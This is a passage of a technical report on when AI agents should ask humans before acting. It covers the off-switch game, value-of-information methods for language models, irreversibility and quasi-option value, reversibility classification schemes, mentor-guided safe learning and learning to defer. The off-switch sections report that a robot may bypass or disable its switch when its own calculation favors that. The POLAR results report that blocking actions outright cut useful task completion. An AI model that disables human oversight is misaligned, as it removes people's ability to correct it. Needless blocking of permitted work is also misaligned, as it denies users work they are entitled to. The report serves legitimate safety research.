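In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can let it proceed or switch it off. A rational human allows the action only when U is positive. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

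Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

For the cleanup script, this is 9 − 4 = $5, the same figure as before. In this game, the incentive to defer is the value of the human's answer. If she is rational, that value can't be negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, and zero when the robot is certain about U.

The result depends on her choice giving the robot information about U. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, regardless of what the script did, waiting would be worth only $2 and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore want the robot to treat a press of the switch as evidence that it has misjudged what she wants.

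People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. To model less extreme cases, they assume that a person errs at random, but less often when more is at stake. In the script example, one setting of their formula describes a developer who allows 73% of safe scripts and under 1% of harmful ones. Waiting for her is worth $6.55, which is still more than the $4 from acting alone. A developer who errs much more often allows 55% of safe scripts and 27% of harmful ones. Waiting for her is worth only $3.60, so the agent should act alone.

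They also derive the trade-off for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the action's real worth, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty makes deferring more valuable, as long as she is more likely to permit better actions. The more confident the robot is in its choice, the more it expects to lose when she overrules it.

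In later analyses, whether a robot defers still depends on its uncertainty and the human's rationality. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too sure of what an irrational human wants has less reason to let her switch it off, but one that is too unsure is of little use. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates preferences from which the robot estimates her utilities. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and may disable it even then.

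A wrong model of the human's preferences is harder to deal with, because the agent computes Δ from its own beliefs. If it believes the script is 99.9% likely to be safe when the true chance is 90%, it values the developer's answer at five cents instead of $5. Almost any interruption then seems too expensive, so the agent is unlikely to ask even though it needs correcting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of such errors to future work. They also note that an agent with other ways to learn about U might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide.

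In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerating that uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The robot in this game defers only when its calculation favors deferring, and with the noisier developer it can favor the opposite. Someone who wants the off switch to work even when the robot thinks she is mistaken needs a rule outside the calculation, like the constraints in Electric Elves. The game also assumes that the human answers immediately and that waiting loses nothing. If asking does cause a loss, a robot that follows the calculation should defer only if Δ exceeds that loss.

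### Estimating the value of a question with language models

To calculate the value of a question, an agent needs probabilities for what the user might want and for how she might answer. Recent methods get both from a language model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a procedure that needs no training:

1. The model assigns probabilities to the possible intentions or facts behind a request.
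2. It writes several candidate questions with a small set of possible answers.
3. For each question, it estimates how likely each answer is, revises its probabilities as if it had heard that answer, and works out how good its best action would then be.
4. It averages over the answers, subtracts the value of acting now, and subtracts the cost of asking.
5. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive. Otherwise it acts.

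Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models. The tasks were guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 conditions, choosing flights to suit a traveller's tastes, and shopping from vague instructions. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct animal guess. In one pair of example games, the method stopped after eight questions about an animal, when the model was 55% confident, but asked 13 about a patient and got the diagnosis right. A rule that stopped at 90% confidence would have asked 17 questions about the animal, but only nine about the patient, and would have got the diagnosis wrong.

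Dong and colleagues compared their method with fixed numbers of questions, prompts that told the model to ask when needed, and confidence thresholds. They report that it matched or beat the best of these after tuning in 18 of 20 conditions, though a slightly lower score could count as a match. With GPT-4.1 and the smallest penalty per question, their method scored 14.14 on the combined guessing and diagnosis task, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold and 14.40 for always asking the maximum number of questions.

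With Gemini, the method's score fell as the cost per question rose. At a cost of 0.05, it beat the best alternative by 5.01 to 3.65. At 0.10 it lost by 1.38 to 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored zero. An agent with correct probabilities wouldn't lose on average by asking, because it would ask only when it expected to gain. The most likely explanation is that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Consistent with this, Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals.

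REVOIR, a method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, lets the assistant learn from the user's corrections after it acts, which most earlier work ignored. It keeps a short list of weighted guesses about what the user wants and simulates the user's answers to possible questions. If the user can correct mistakes, it simulates those corrections too. It asks a question only if asking is worth more than acting now and possibly being corrected.

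ADAPT simulates a household where an assistant cooks for someone with unstated preferences. In this test, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of people it had seen no examples of. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. Without any example users, it roughly tied with that assistant while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

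The other test used ambiguous factual questions, on which an automated judge scored answers from 0 to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a variant that asked whatever would most reduce its uncertainty. With a small Llama model, REVOIR scored 0.55 with an average of 5.6 questions. The variant asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54, because it kept resolving uncertainty that didn't affect the answer. When users could correct answers, REVOIR scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections combined, while the variant scored 0.58 with 6.9. Another method, which generated 20 responses and took a majority vote on whether to ask, scored 0.56, slightly above REVOIR's 0.55, with about as many questions but more computation.

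Additional general reasoning didn't replace this calculation. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort without REVOIR, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. It seems to have used the extra effort to answer whichever interpretation it had already picked.

Acting first and taking corrections later is efficient for a factual answer, which the user can easily reject. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a file, a later correction can't restore it. REVOIR can represent this by treating an action as final, but someone has to specify which actions are final.

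### When many agents share one person

Dong and colleagues consider one assistant with one user, as do Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. Wang and colleagues model several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question per period. Each agent lacks one requirement. The agent can search existing records for the requirement, submit a question to the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can withdraw the question if a search succeeds first.

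An agent with nothing else to do should, while its question is pending, keep searching as long as

q(η + w/a) > c.

Here q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the person's answering time, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the chance that she is available in a given period, and c is the cost of a search. A successful search saves the person's answering time and an expected wait of 1/a periods. In one worked example, the agent should send a low-cost question at once and keep searching until five searches have failed.

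An agent with other work to do may be right to ask a person sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer, whereas searching the records itself would interrupt that work. An idle agent loses time while it waits, so it may do better to search the records first. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses someone's attention.

The question a person should answer first depends on the other tasks in the queue. In one example, task A is urgent but its requirement is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its requirement probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, she should answer A first. If task C, which only she can resolve, is also waiting, she should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because the agent will probably resolve A without her and leave her free for C.

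Solving this exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues instead solve every pair of tasks and calculate how much sharing a person adds to the pair's cost. If both tasks have finished their other work and need her answer, the added cost is the smaller of their delay costs per period, multiplied by the expected wait, 1/a. Their policy adds up these pairwise costs when choosing what to do next. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task and 29% less than searching once before asking. Compared with a policy that ignored the queue, it saved 1% on these small sets and 12% with 48 tasks.

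Language models then carried out procurement tasks, with the policies choosing when to search and when to ask. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the policy that accounted for the queue saved 11% on average over the one that ignored it. The standard deviation was 27% over just ten sets of tasks, so the model's prediction of 9% is better evidence than the measured figure. The model can be used to work out how to divide a person's limited attention among questions, but because its agents never act on a guess, it can't be used to work out when an agent should risk being wrong instead of asking.

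### Where the cost figures come from

Each of these methods needs a penalty for asking a question, and in all three papers from 2026 the researchers chose that penalty themselves. The people answering were simulated or scripted, so the questions took up no one's time.

| Method | Price of a question | What that implies |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.20 | At 0.05, a correct diagnosis is worth 200 questions and a correct animal 20 |
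| REVOIR, household tasks | 0.0005 | One extra percentage point of satisfied preferences is worth 20 questions |
| REVOIR, factual questions | Free within a word budget, then rising | A message of twice the budget costs as much as a perfect answer is worth |
| Wang and colleagues, simulated tasks | 0.1 to submit, 0.5 to answer | For a task of average urgency, about as much as a third of a period's delay |

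Some of these fees were set to suit the experiment more than to reflect any user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the household fee very low because the methods they compared against didn't account for fees. Dong and colleagues call modelling mental effort an open problem and use a flat fee as a first approximation, but they did test a range of fees, which shows how much a result depends on the fee chosen. With Gemini, their method led at lower fees and fell behind somewhere between 0.05 and 0.10. They give no evidence of which fee would be realistic for a patient or shopper.

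With a fixed penalty for asking, the agent also counts the fortieth approval request of the day the same as the first, though each interruption may be more annoying by then. And if the developer has started approving everything out of habit, the agent will still calculate that it should ask.

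## How irreversibility should change the threshold

Stakes and irreversibility are different, though this report has so far treated a permanent deletion simply as a high-stakes mistake. If an agent moves a million dollars to the wrong account within the same company, the stakes are high, but a bookkeeper can move the money back in a minute. Permanently deleting a scratch file is irreversible but hardly matters.

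Irreversibility makes a mistake worse, because the agent has to accept the whole loss instead of repairing it. It also stops the agent from using what it learns later to change the decision. Economists studied this second effect in the 1970s, in debates about building on wild land. A planner who preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but can't undo clearing it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that comparing average costs and benefits therefore undervalues preservation when the planner will know more later, by an amount called the quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

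### A two-period example

Suppose an agent can delete a folder of old logs. Deleting them frees space worth $10 if nobody needs them, but causes a $10 loss if somebody does. The agent estimates a 0.6 probability that nobody needs them. A colleague who is familiar with the folder will be back tomorrow, and waiting a day costs $1.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete now, permanently | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = $2 |
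| Wait a day and ask the colleague | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = $5 |
| Wait a day and learn nothing | 2 − 1 = $1 |
| Delete now, if a mistake costs $2 in total to undo | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = $5.20 |

An agent that considers only deleting now or never deleting will delete, because never deleting is worth $0 and deleting now is worth more. Waiting for the colleague is better than either, because she prevents the deletion in the 40% of cases where it would be a mistake.

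*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines quasi-option value as the value of postponing if you will learn something in the meantime, minus the value of postponing if you won't. Here that is 5 − 1 = $4. Economists also use a related figure from investment theory, which measures how much the chance to wait improves on the best now-or-never choice. Here that is 5 − 2 = $3. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, calls this second figure "quasi-option value" instead. Both definitions lead to the same decision if used consistently.

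If a backup means the deletion can be undone for $2, deleting at once beats waiting by 20 cents, even though the agent's confidence and the value of the logs haven't changed. But this assumes that someone notices every mistake in time. If more than about 6% of mistakes go unnoticed until they cost the full $10, waiting is better again.

In the example, when the deletion is permanent, the agent should delete the logs at once only if it is at least 90% sure that nobody needs them. When a mistake costs $2 to undo, 50% is enough. Chow's rule gives these thresholds as 1 − c/L, where c is the $1 delay and L is the loss that remains after the best available repair, $10 in the first case and $2 in the second. So the ordinary cost rule handles irreversibility correctly if L is right and the colleague's answer is the only thing the agent could learn.

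The rule omits the option of waiting for information that the human can't yet provide. For example, nobody may know today whether the logs matter, but an audit next month will settle it. An agent that considers only acting and asking would ask, get no useful answer, and then delete the logs.

### Delay is worth only what the agent learns

A pause before an irreversible action is useful only if someone checks something during the pause or new evidence arrives. According to the OECD chapter, quasi-option value cannot arise where there is no potential to learn. Waiting a day and learning nothing is worth $1, which is less than deleting immediately. An agent that holds a deletion for 24 hours without notifying anyone gains nothing from the delay.

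Sometimes the only way to learn is to act. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. The prospect of learning is then a reason to do some of the development now. They thought this was uncommon in environmental decisions, since biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing it.

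Software agents can often run an easily reversed experiment. If an agent renames a log folder, a program that reads it every night will fail by morning, and the agent can restore the old name in a second. This is much safer than deleting the folder to see what breaks, though an overnight test won't reveal a program that reads the folder once a year.

The agent might also delete only some of the logs. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some conclusions about option value need to change when the choice is a matter of degree. The prospect of learning more usually favors caution about an irreversible step. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this tendency holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later.

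### Counting irreversibility twice

Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development, a charge that corrects the decision of someone who ignores future information. In the log example, an agent that ignores the colleague's return would value waiting at $1 and deleting at $2. Subtracting the $4 tax lowers the value of deleting to −$2, so the agent correctly waits.

But an agent that has already counted the value of what it will learn by waiting must not also apply the tax. Suppose the disk is nearly full and a day's delay costs $5 instead of $1. Waiting for the colleague is now worth 6 − 5 = $1, and deleting is still worth $2, so the agent should delete. If it also subtracts the $4 tax for irreversibility, deleting appears to be worth −$2, so it waits and loses an expected $1. A developer makes the same error by setting L to the full value of the lost data and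 then doubling it "because deletion is permanent", since the full value already assumes that nobody can recover the data.

The economist Myrick Freeman warned that analysts cannot estimate quasi-option value separately and add it to the other benefits, and Fisher and Hanemann agreed on this point. Calculating the value requires working out the best sequence of decisions, and anyone who has done that already knows what to do.

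Arrow and Fisher also rejected the idea that irreversible actions are always wrong. They wrote that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which are then weighed against its costs as usual. If the agent in the log example were 95% sure, it would be right to delete the folder permanently without waiting.

### Four ways to build it in

The simplest design is to include the larger loss from a hard-to-undo mistake when weighing acting against asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) does this for a robot that has failed at a task and must choose between attempting a repair on its own and asking a person. A wrong repair counts as ten times as bad as a retry, because the robot has to carry it out, undo it and start over. A question counts as three times as bad as a retry, and the person's answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. With these numbers, the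 robot should ask if its diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. Under the same formula, if nobody could undo a wrong repair and it counted as 100 times as bad as a retry, the threshold would rise to 91%. It would never pass about 94%, however large the loss, because the person is sometimes wrong too.

This design needs only one extra number, but that number may be little more than a guess. Guessing too low can waste far more than guessing too high. Suppose an agent is 97% sure and a question costs $20. If it believes a $500 file is worth $10,000, it asks when it should have acted, and wastes $5 on average. If it believes a $10,000 file is worth $500, it acts when it should have asked, and wastes $280 on average. So when in doubt, it is better to guess high, at least while questions are cheap.

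Some systems can't represent the larger loss. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) examines planners that score a possible future by its distance from the goal. Breaking something takes one step, but undoing the damage may take a great many. If the planner's measure of distance is the same in both directions, its penalty for an irreversible outcome has a ceiling that doesn't rise with the length of the task.

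An explicit option term makes the agent compare sequences of actions, such as "rename the folder, wait a week, then delete". It is the only one of the four designs that distinguishes a useful delay from a useless one. However, the agent must forecast what it will learn and when, which is harder than estimating a loss. The agent may also gain more from finding out what is in the folder than from modelling the value of waiting in detail. The OECD describes a similar result in a study of Costa Rican forests, where quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation problems, such as pricing the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

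An agent can do whatever is most useful as long as the chance of an irreparable outcome stays below a limit. This avoids having to put a number on how bad the outcome would be, which is attractive when any number would be arbitrary, as with deaths. The limit has to cover the whole deployment, though. An agent that accepts a one-in-10,000 risk on each of 10,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one such outcome. To keep the total near 1%, it would have to limit each action to about one in a million, and few agents can estimate probabilities that small. The agent also treats every risk below the limit as acceptable, so it would take a risk just under the limit for a trivial gain.

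Researchers usually study such caps as constrained Markov decision processes, models in which an agent seeks reward subject to a safety limit. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the closest existing guarantees assume that the agent starts with a policy it knows is safe, returns periodically to a starting state, and observes how much each action counts against the safety limit. A new agent on a production server has none of these advantages.

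Under mandatory approval, developers list certain actions, such as deleting production data, and the agent must get permission each time it wants to take one. This works even if the agent is overconfident or doesn't notice how much damage a command could do. It also keeps the agent within the limits of its authority, which the other designs don't. But the list may omit a dangerous action, and it doesn't account for how busy the approver is. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent should ask immediately when submitting a question imposes little burden, but only after six failed searches when the burden is very high. A fixed list requires the same approval in both cases. And if approvers start granting permission out of habit, the requirement no longer provides real protection.

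All four designs can go wrong when doing nothing is also irreversible. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where postponing action avoids sunk costs but lets warming continue. Suppose an agent sees an intruder copying the customer database at three in the morning. More records are disclosed while the agent waits for approval, and the disclosure can't be undone. A cost rule can handle this if c includes the harm from delay. A cap works only if disasters that inaction allows also count toward it. An approval list needs emergency exceptions, limited to reversible actions where possible, so the agent could disconnect the server but not erase it.

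### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are permanent

The designs so far assume that the agent has some idea of which actions are dangerous. A new agent may not, and it can't find out by trial and error if one error is fatal. Plaut and colleagues study whether such an agent can learn safely by asking a person, called the mentor, for help, and eventually stop needing to ask.

In their model, the agent faces T situations in turn. In each, it either chooses an action or queries the mentor, who shows what she would do. Every action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes μ. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own:

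R = ∏ μₜ(mentor's action) − ∏ μₜ(agent's action).

As the number of rounds T grows, the agent's total regret and the share of rounds in which it queries the mentor should both approach zero. Requiring total regret to approach zero is much stricter than requiring average regret to fall.

The main assumption is local generalization. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is almost as safe in a similar one, and the difference in safety is at most a constant times the distance between the situations. Without an assumption like this, nothing the mentor does in one case would help the agent in another.

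Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of decisions on which the agent queries its mentor approaches zero. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

To see why, imagine that situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous. A separate coin flip decides which is which in each section, so a query in one reveals nothing about the others. The dangerous action is worst in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, so the danger never changes abruptly and local generalization holds.

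Suppose the agent faces a million situations, divided into 10,000 sections, and makes 1,000 queries. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, which makes about 450,000 wrong actions. With the constant set to 1, each carries an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000. In the proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of queries but more slowly than the number of situations, T. This is because the agent could query every section if there were too few, and local generalization would make each mistake almost harmless if there were too many.

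The outlook improves if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern that the agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. Formally, her policy must belong to a known class with a finite "dimension", a measure of how many arbitrary patterns the class can produce. "Delete anything older than N days", with N unknown, is a simple class. (For some classes, including this one, the result also requires that situations don't concentrate too heavily in a few places.)

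The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, and queries the mentor in occasional randomly chosen rounds. Policies that disagree with her lose weight.
2. In other rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
3. If the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar situation during an earlier request for help, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks for help and records her action.

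The weights keep the number of mistakes small. The similarity check limits the harm from each mistake, because the agent acts without asking only when the mentor took the same action in a similar case. Plaut and colleagues prove that together they make the total regret and the share of queries approach zero. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can also be reckless.

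A useful agent must do more than avoid catastrophe, and the 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards when its actions have permanent effects. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that it can. They illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and an agent without help can't know which is which. They score the agent against a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that lands in Hell scores poorly even if it does its best there.

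The new proof shows that any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also does well here. If an agent has a one in 1,000 total chance of reaching a state the mentor would have avoided, it loses on average about a thousandth of the available reward that way. The average loss per round and the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor therefore both approach zero, even with infinitely many possible states and no resets.

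They approach it very slowly, however. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of rounds with queries shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)) after T rounds. Leaving out constant factors, that is about 3% after a million rounds when n is 1, but 53% when n is 10. With n at 10, the bound would not reach 1% until round 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an initial set of examples could reduce the need for queries.

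The theorems also assume that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which would make it a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists. The nightly backups and the pre-migration copy may look alike to an agent that compares file names and sizes, even though only the nightly backups can be replaced. If the agent doesn't also compare who owns the files and whether other copies exist, it will treat the pre-migration copy as familiar and go ahead without asking. The theorems support asking for help in unfamiliar situations, but they don't show that today's agents can recognize them.

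### Classifying actions by reversibility

Several schemes from 2026 try to classify actions in advance by whether an agent can undo them. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further step can make the result acceptable. Irreversible actions can't be undone or compensated for. They designed the scheme for users who change their minds while an agent is working. Even an agent that plans well can't recall a delivered email, so they suggest putting irreversible steps last. This also gives the agent more time to learn before it has to ask.

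Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and attach a default policy to each:

| Class | Default policy |
|---|---|
| No effect | Act |
| Restorable | Act, then notify |
| Compensable at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Never act without explicit authorization |

An action counts as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A file edit therefore becomes restorable if the system confirms that it saved a copy before the edit.

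*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) measures reversibility by the budget needed to undo an action instead of sorting actions into classes. It distinguishes the smallest budget that might allow recovery from one that is enough even in the worst case. If no acceptable budget covers the worst case, the agent can escalate before acting. For example, a shopping agent could add an item to a cart freely but might need approval to place an order that is expensive to return.

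The schemes can classify the same email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the agent can delete the stored message. Neither label suits every email, because whether a correction helps depends on what the email disclosed. A correction fixes a wrong meeting time, so treating that email as irreversible causes a needless interruption. If the email contained the customer list, a correction is useless and it is dangerous to
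treat the email as compensable.

The schemes mostly agree that deleting a file is irreversible if the data is unique and has no backup, and restorable if the agent can put a saved copy back. But in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a whole file to its earlier state always erased any work a colleague had done since. Merging the versions saved her work when she had edited a different paragraph. When she had edited the same line, the merging procedure left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

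A payment's class can change over time. Zhai and colleagues treat a settled transaction as irreversible and a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee as compensable. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, a payment with a guaranteed refund at a known fee would be compensable, while one whose refund depends on the recipient's goodwill would be hard to recover. They caution that having a refund command doesn't prove that the consequences are bounded. A worst-case budget handles this well because it has to cover the case in which the recipient refuses.

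Even people applying the same scheme may disagree. Sufi reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, and his class matched the project's draft registry for only 75. He chose a higher class for 67, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

The rules also require many approvals. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, to see where their rules would have stopped it. In 1,209 harmless runs, the rules would have required 1,904 approvals. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without needing approval. Allowing the agent to save a copy first removed only one of the 1,904 approvals, because few of the actions were private file edits.

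Refusing outright can prevent more useful work than asking a person first. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each action from 0 to 1 by how well the agent could reverse it, and gives a sequence of actions the score of its least reversible step. In the main test, the system blocked any change scoring below 0.80 instead of asking a person. On simulated customer-service tasks, average task scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task type. A small Llama model improved from 0.29 to 0.47 on airline tasks, but the strongest model tested fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on the same tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail ones. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm. Blocking probably hurts stronger agents more because more of their irreversible actions are correct, which the reversibility score doesn't measure.

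## Experiments on recorded human decisions

To decide whether to hand over a case, a system needs an estimate of how likely the human is to get it right. Learning to defer gets this estimate from records of past decisions. Each record contains the input, the correct answer, and the answer a person gave. Researchers call this person the expert, even when she is an online worker labelling photographs. Because the records include the expert's mistakes, a system can learn which kinds of cases she gets wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju instead counted the recorded decision as correct.

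### The loss and the best policy

Suppose a system can either answer a case x itself or defer it. Let y be the correct answer, ŷ the model's answer and m the expert's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define a loss for the whole system:

- 1[ŷ ≠ y] if it predicts
- 1[m ≠ y] + c(x) if it defers

A bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The fee c(x) for consulting the expert is expressed relative to the cost of one error, so if an error costs $1,000 and consulting her costs $20, c(x) is 0.02.

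Let p(x) be the probability of the likeliest answer, given everything the model can see, and h(x) the probability that the expert is right. The expected loss is 1 − p(x) from predicting and 1 − h(x) + c(x) from deferring, so the best policy is to defer when

h(x) − c(x) > p(x).

This is the earlier rule for a fallible human, (h − p)L > c, with L set to 1. The expert may also have information that isn't in the model's inputs, such as how a patient answers questions. The system needs only her accuracy on cases with similar inputs, not the extra information itself.

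Selective prediction uses only p(x). This difference matters in the following three cases, where selective prediction has a confidence threshold of 0.75 and learning to defer has no penalty for deferring.

| Model right | Expert right | Selective prediction | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.80 | hand over | defer |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | predict | predict |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | hand over | predict |

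If the three cases are equally common, selective prediction gets 75% right, no better than the model alone, while learning to defer gets 78%. Changing the confidence threshold would not help, because the model's confidence is lower in the third case than in the first, so any threshold that sends the first to the expert also sends the third. With a fee of 0.15, the expert's advantage in the first case is smaller than the fee, so the system should answer all three itself.

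The loss can also account for stakes. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the loss for deferring to α·1[m ≠ y] + β, where α is the weight of the expert's mistakes and β is the fee. Mozannar and Sontag's version allows a different penalty for each kind of error. But as Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) note in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, most research on learning to defer counts every error as 1 and sets the fee to zero. Most of the experiments below therefore test whether a system can find the cases where a person does better, not whether it defers more readily when a mistake would be expensive or permanent.

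### Training a system to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. In their example, a model that is bad at recognizing melanomas without pigment should pass those cases to a doctor, unless the doctor is even worse at them. Their model outputs an answer and a probability of passing the case on, and training adjusts both to improve the final decision, whoever makes it. They proved that if the expert's expected loss is the same on every case, the method reduces to ordinary rejection with a fixed penalty for each case passed on.

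Madras and colleagues tested their method on records of criminal defendants, predicting who would reoffend, and on insurance records, predicting patients' health. Neither dataset contained decisions by judges or doctors, so they trained a second classifier to simulate the expert and gave it extra information. For the defendants, this was whether the person had gone on to reoffend violently, which partly reveals the outcome being predicted. The simulated expert was wrong 24% of the time and the model 29%.

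The most informative test flipped the simulated expert's decisions on younger defendants 30% of the time, which made the expert less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems were still more accurate than either the expert or the model alone, because they deferred to the expert on more of the older defendants. A system trained only to reject uncertain cases was less accurate at every rate of deferral.

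Training on the system loss directly is difficult because it jumps between 0 and 1, while a neural network learns through small adjustments that each have to change the loss slightly. Researchers use a smooth replacement, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag built one by treating "defer" as an extra class. If there are K possible answers, the network produces K + 1 scores and converts them into shares q that add up to 1. The surrogate is

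−log q(y) − 1[m = y] · log q(defer).

The first term rewards the network for putting a large share on the correct answer. The second rewards it for putting a large share on deferring, but only when the expert was right.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that this surrogate is consistent, which means that a network that minimized it perfectly, with unlimited data and the ability to represent any function, would make the same decisions as the best policy. This follows from averaging the surrogate over many cases that look alike, which gives each answer a weight equal to its probability and deferring a weight of h. The shares that minimize this average are proportional to the weights, so the most likely answer gets p/(1 + h) and deferring gets h/(1 + h). In the first case in the table, these shares are 0.39 and 0.44, so the system defers. In the third, they are 0.40 and 0.33, so it predicts.

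Their main baseline trained one model to answer and another to predict whether the expert would be right, then used whichever was more confident.

| Data | Expert | Baseline | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 2,000 for training | Simulated: perfect on five of ten categories, guesses on the rest | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | Sampled from people's recorded answers | 95.1% | 96.3% |
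| Tweets, sorted by offensiveness | Simulated: less accurate on tweets in African-American English | 92.4% | 92.9% |

The large gain in the first row came from a shortage of data and an expert with unusually clear-cut strengths. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, the average gain over the baseline was about one percentage point. CIFAR-10H contains about 50 people's answers for each photograph, and the simulated expert gave one of them at random. This expert alone was right 95.2% of the time. The system was about one point more accurate than that and handled 52% of the photographs itself. Because the expert's answers came from many people, it had the weaknesses they share, such as confusing cats with something else, but none of the peculiarities of one person.

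Mozannar and Sontag also tried a loss modelled on the one from *Predict Responsibly*, and the system learned never to defer. The network had memorized its training photographs, so its predictions on them looked perfect and deferring to the expert seemed to offer no benefit.

Consistency is a limited guarantee in practice, because real networks are trained on limited data and can't represent every function. Suppose the cases come from two groups, the expert is always right on one, and a simple model can learn either group but not both. The model should learn the group the expert is bad at and defer to the expert on the other. In 200 similar simulated problems, the surrogate with the consistency guarantee did no better than the baseline. A modified version that ignored the correct answer whenever the expert was right beat the baseline by 6.4 points, although the consistency theorem doesn't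 cover this version.

A second guarantee, realizable consistency, addresses this problem. It means that if some combination of model and deferral rule available to the system makes no errors, training will find one. According to Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), researchers showed in 2023 that the early surrogates lack this property, and a family of losses published in 2024 was the first to combine it with ordinary consistency. Realizable consistency applies only when an error-free combination exists, which is true of few real problems.

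### Getting usable probabilities

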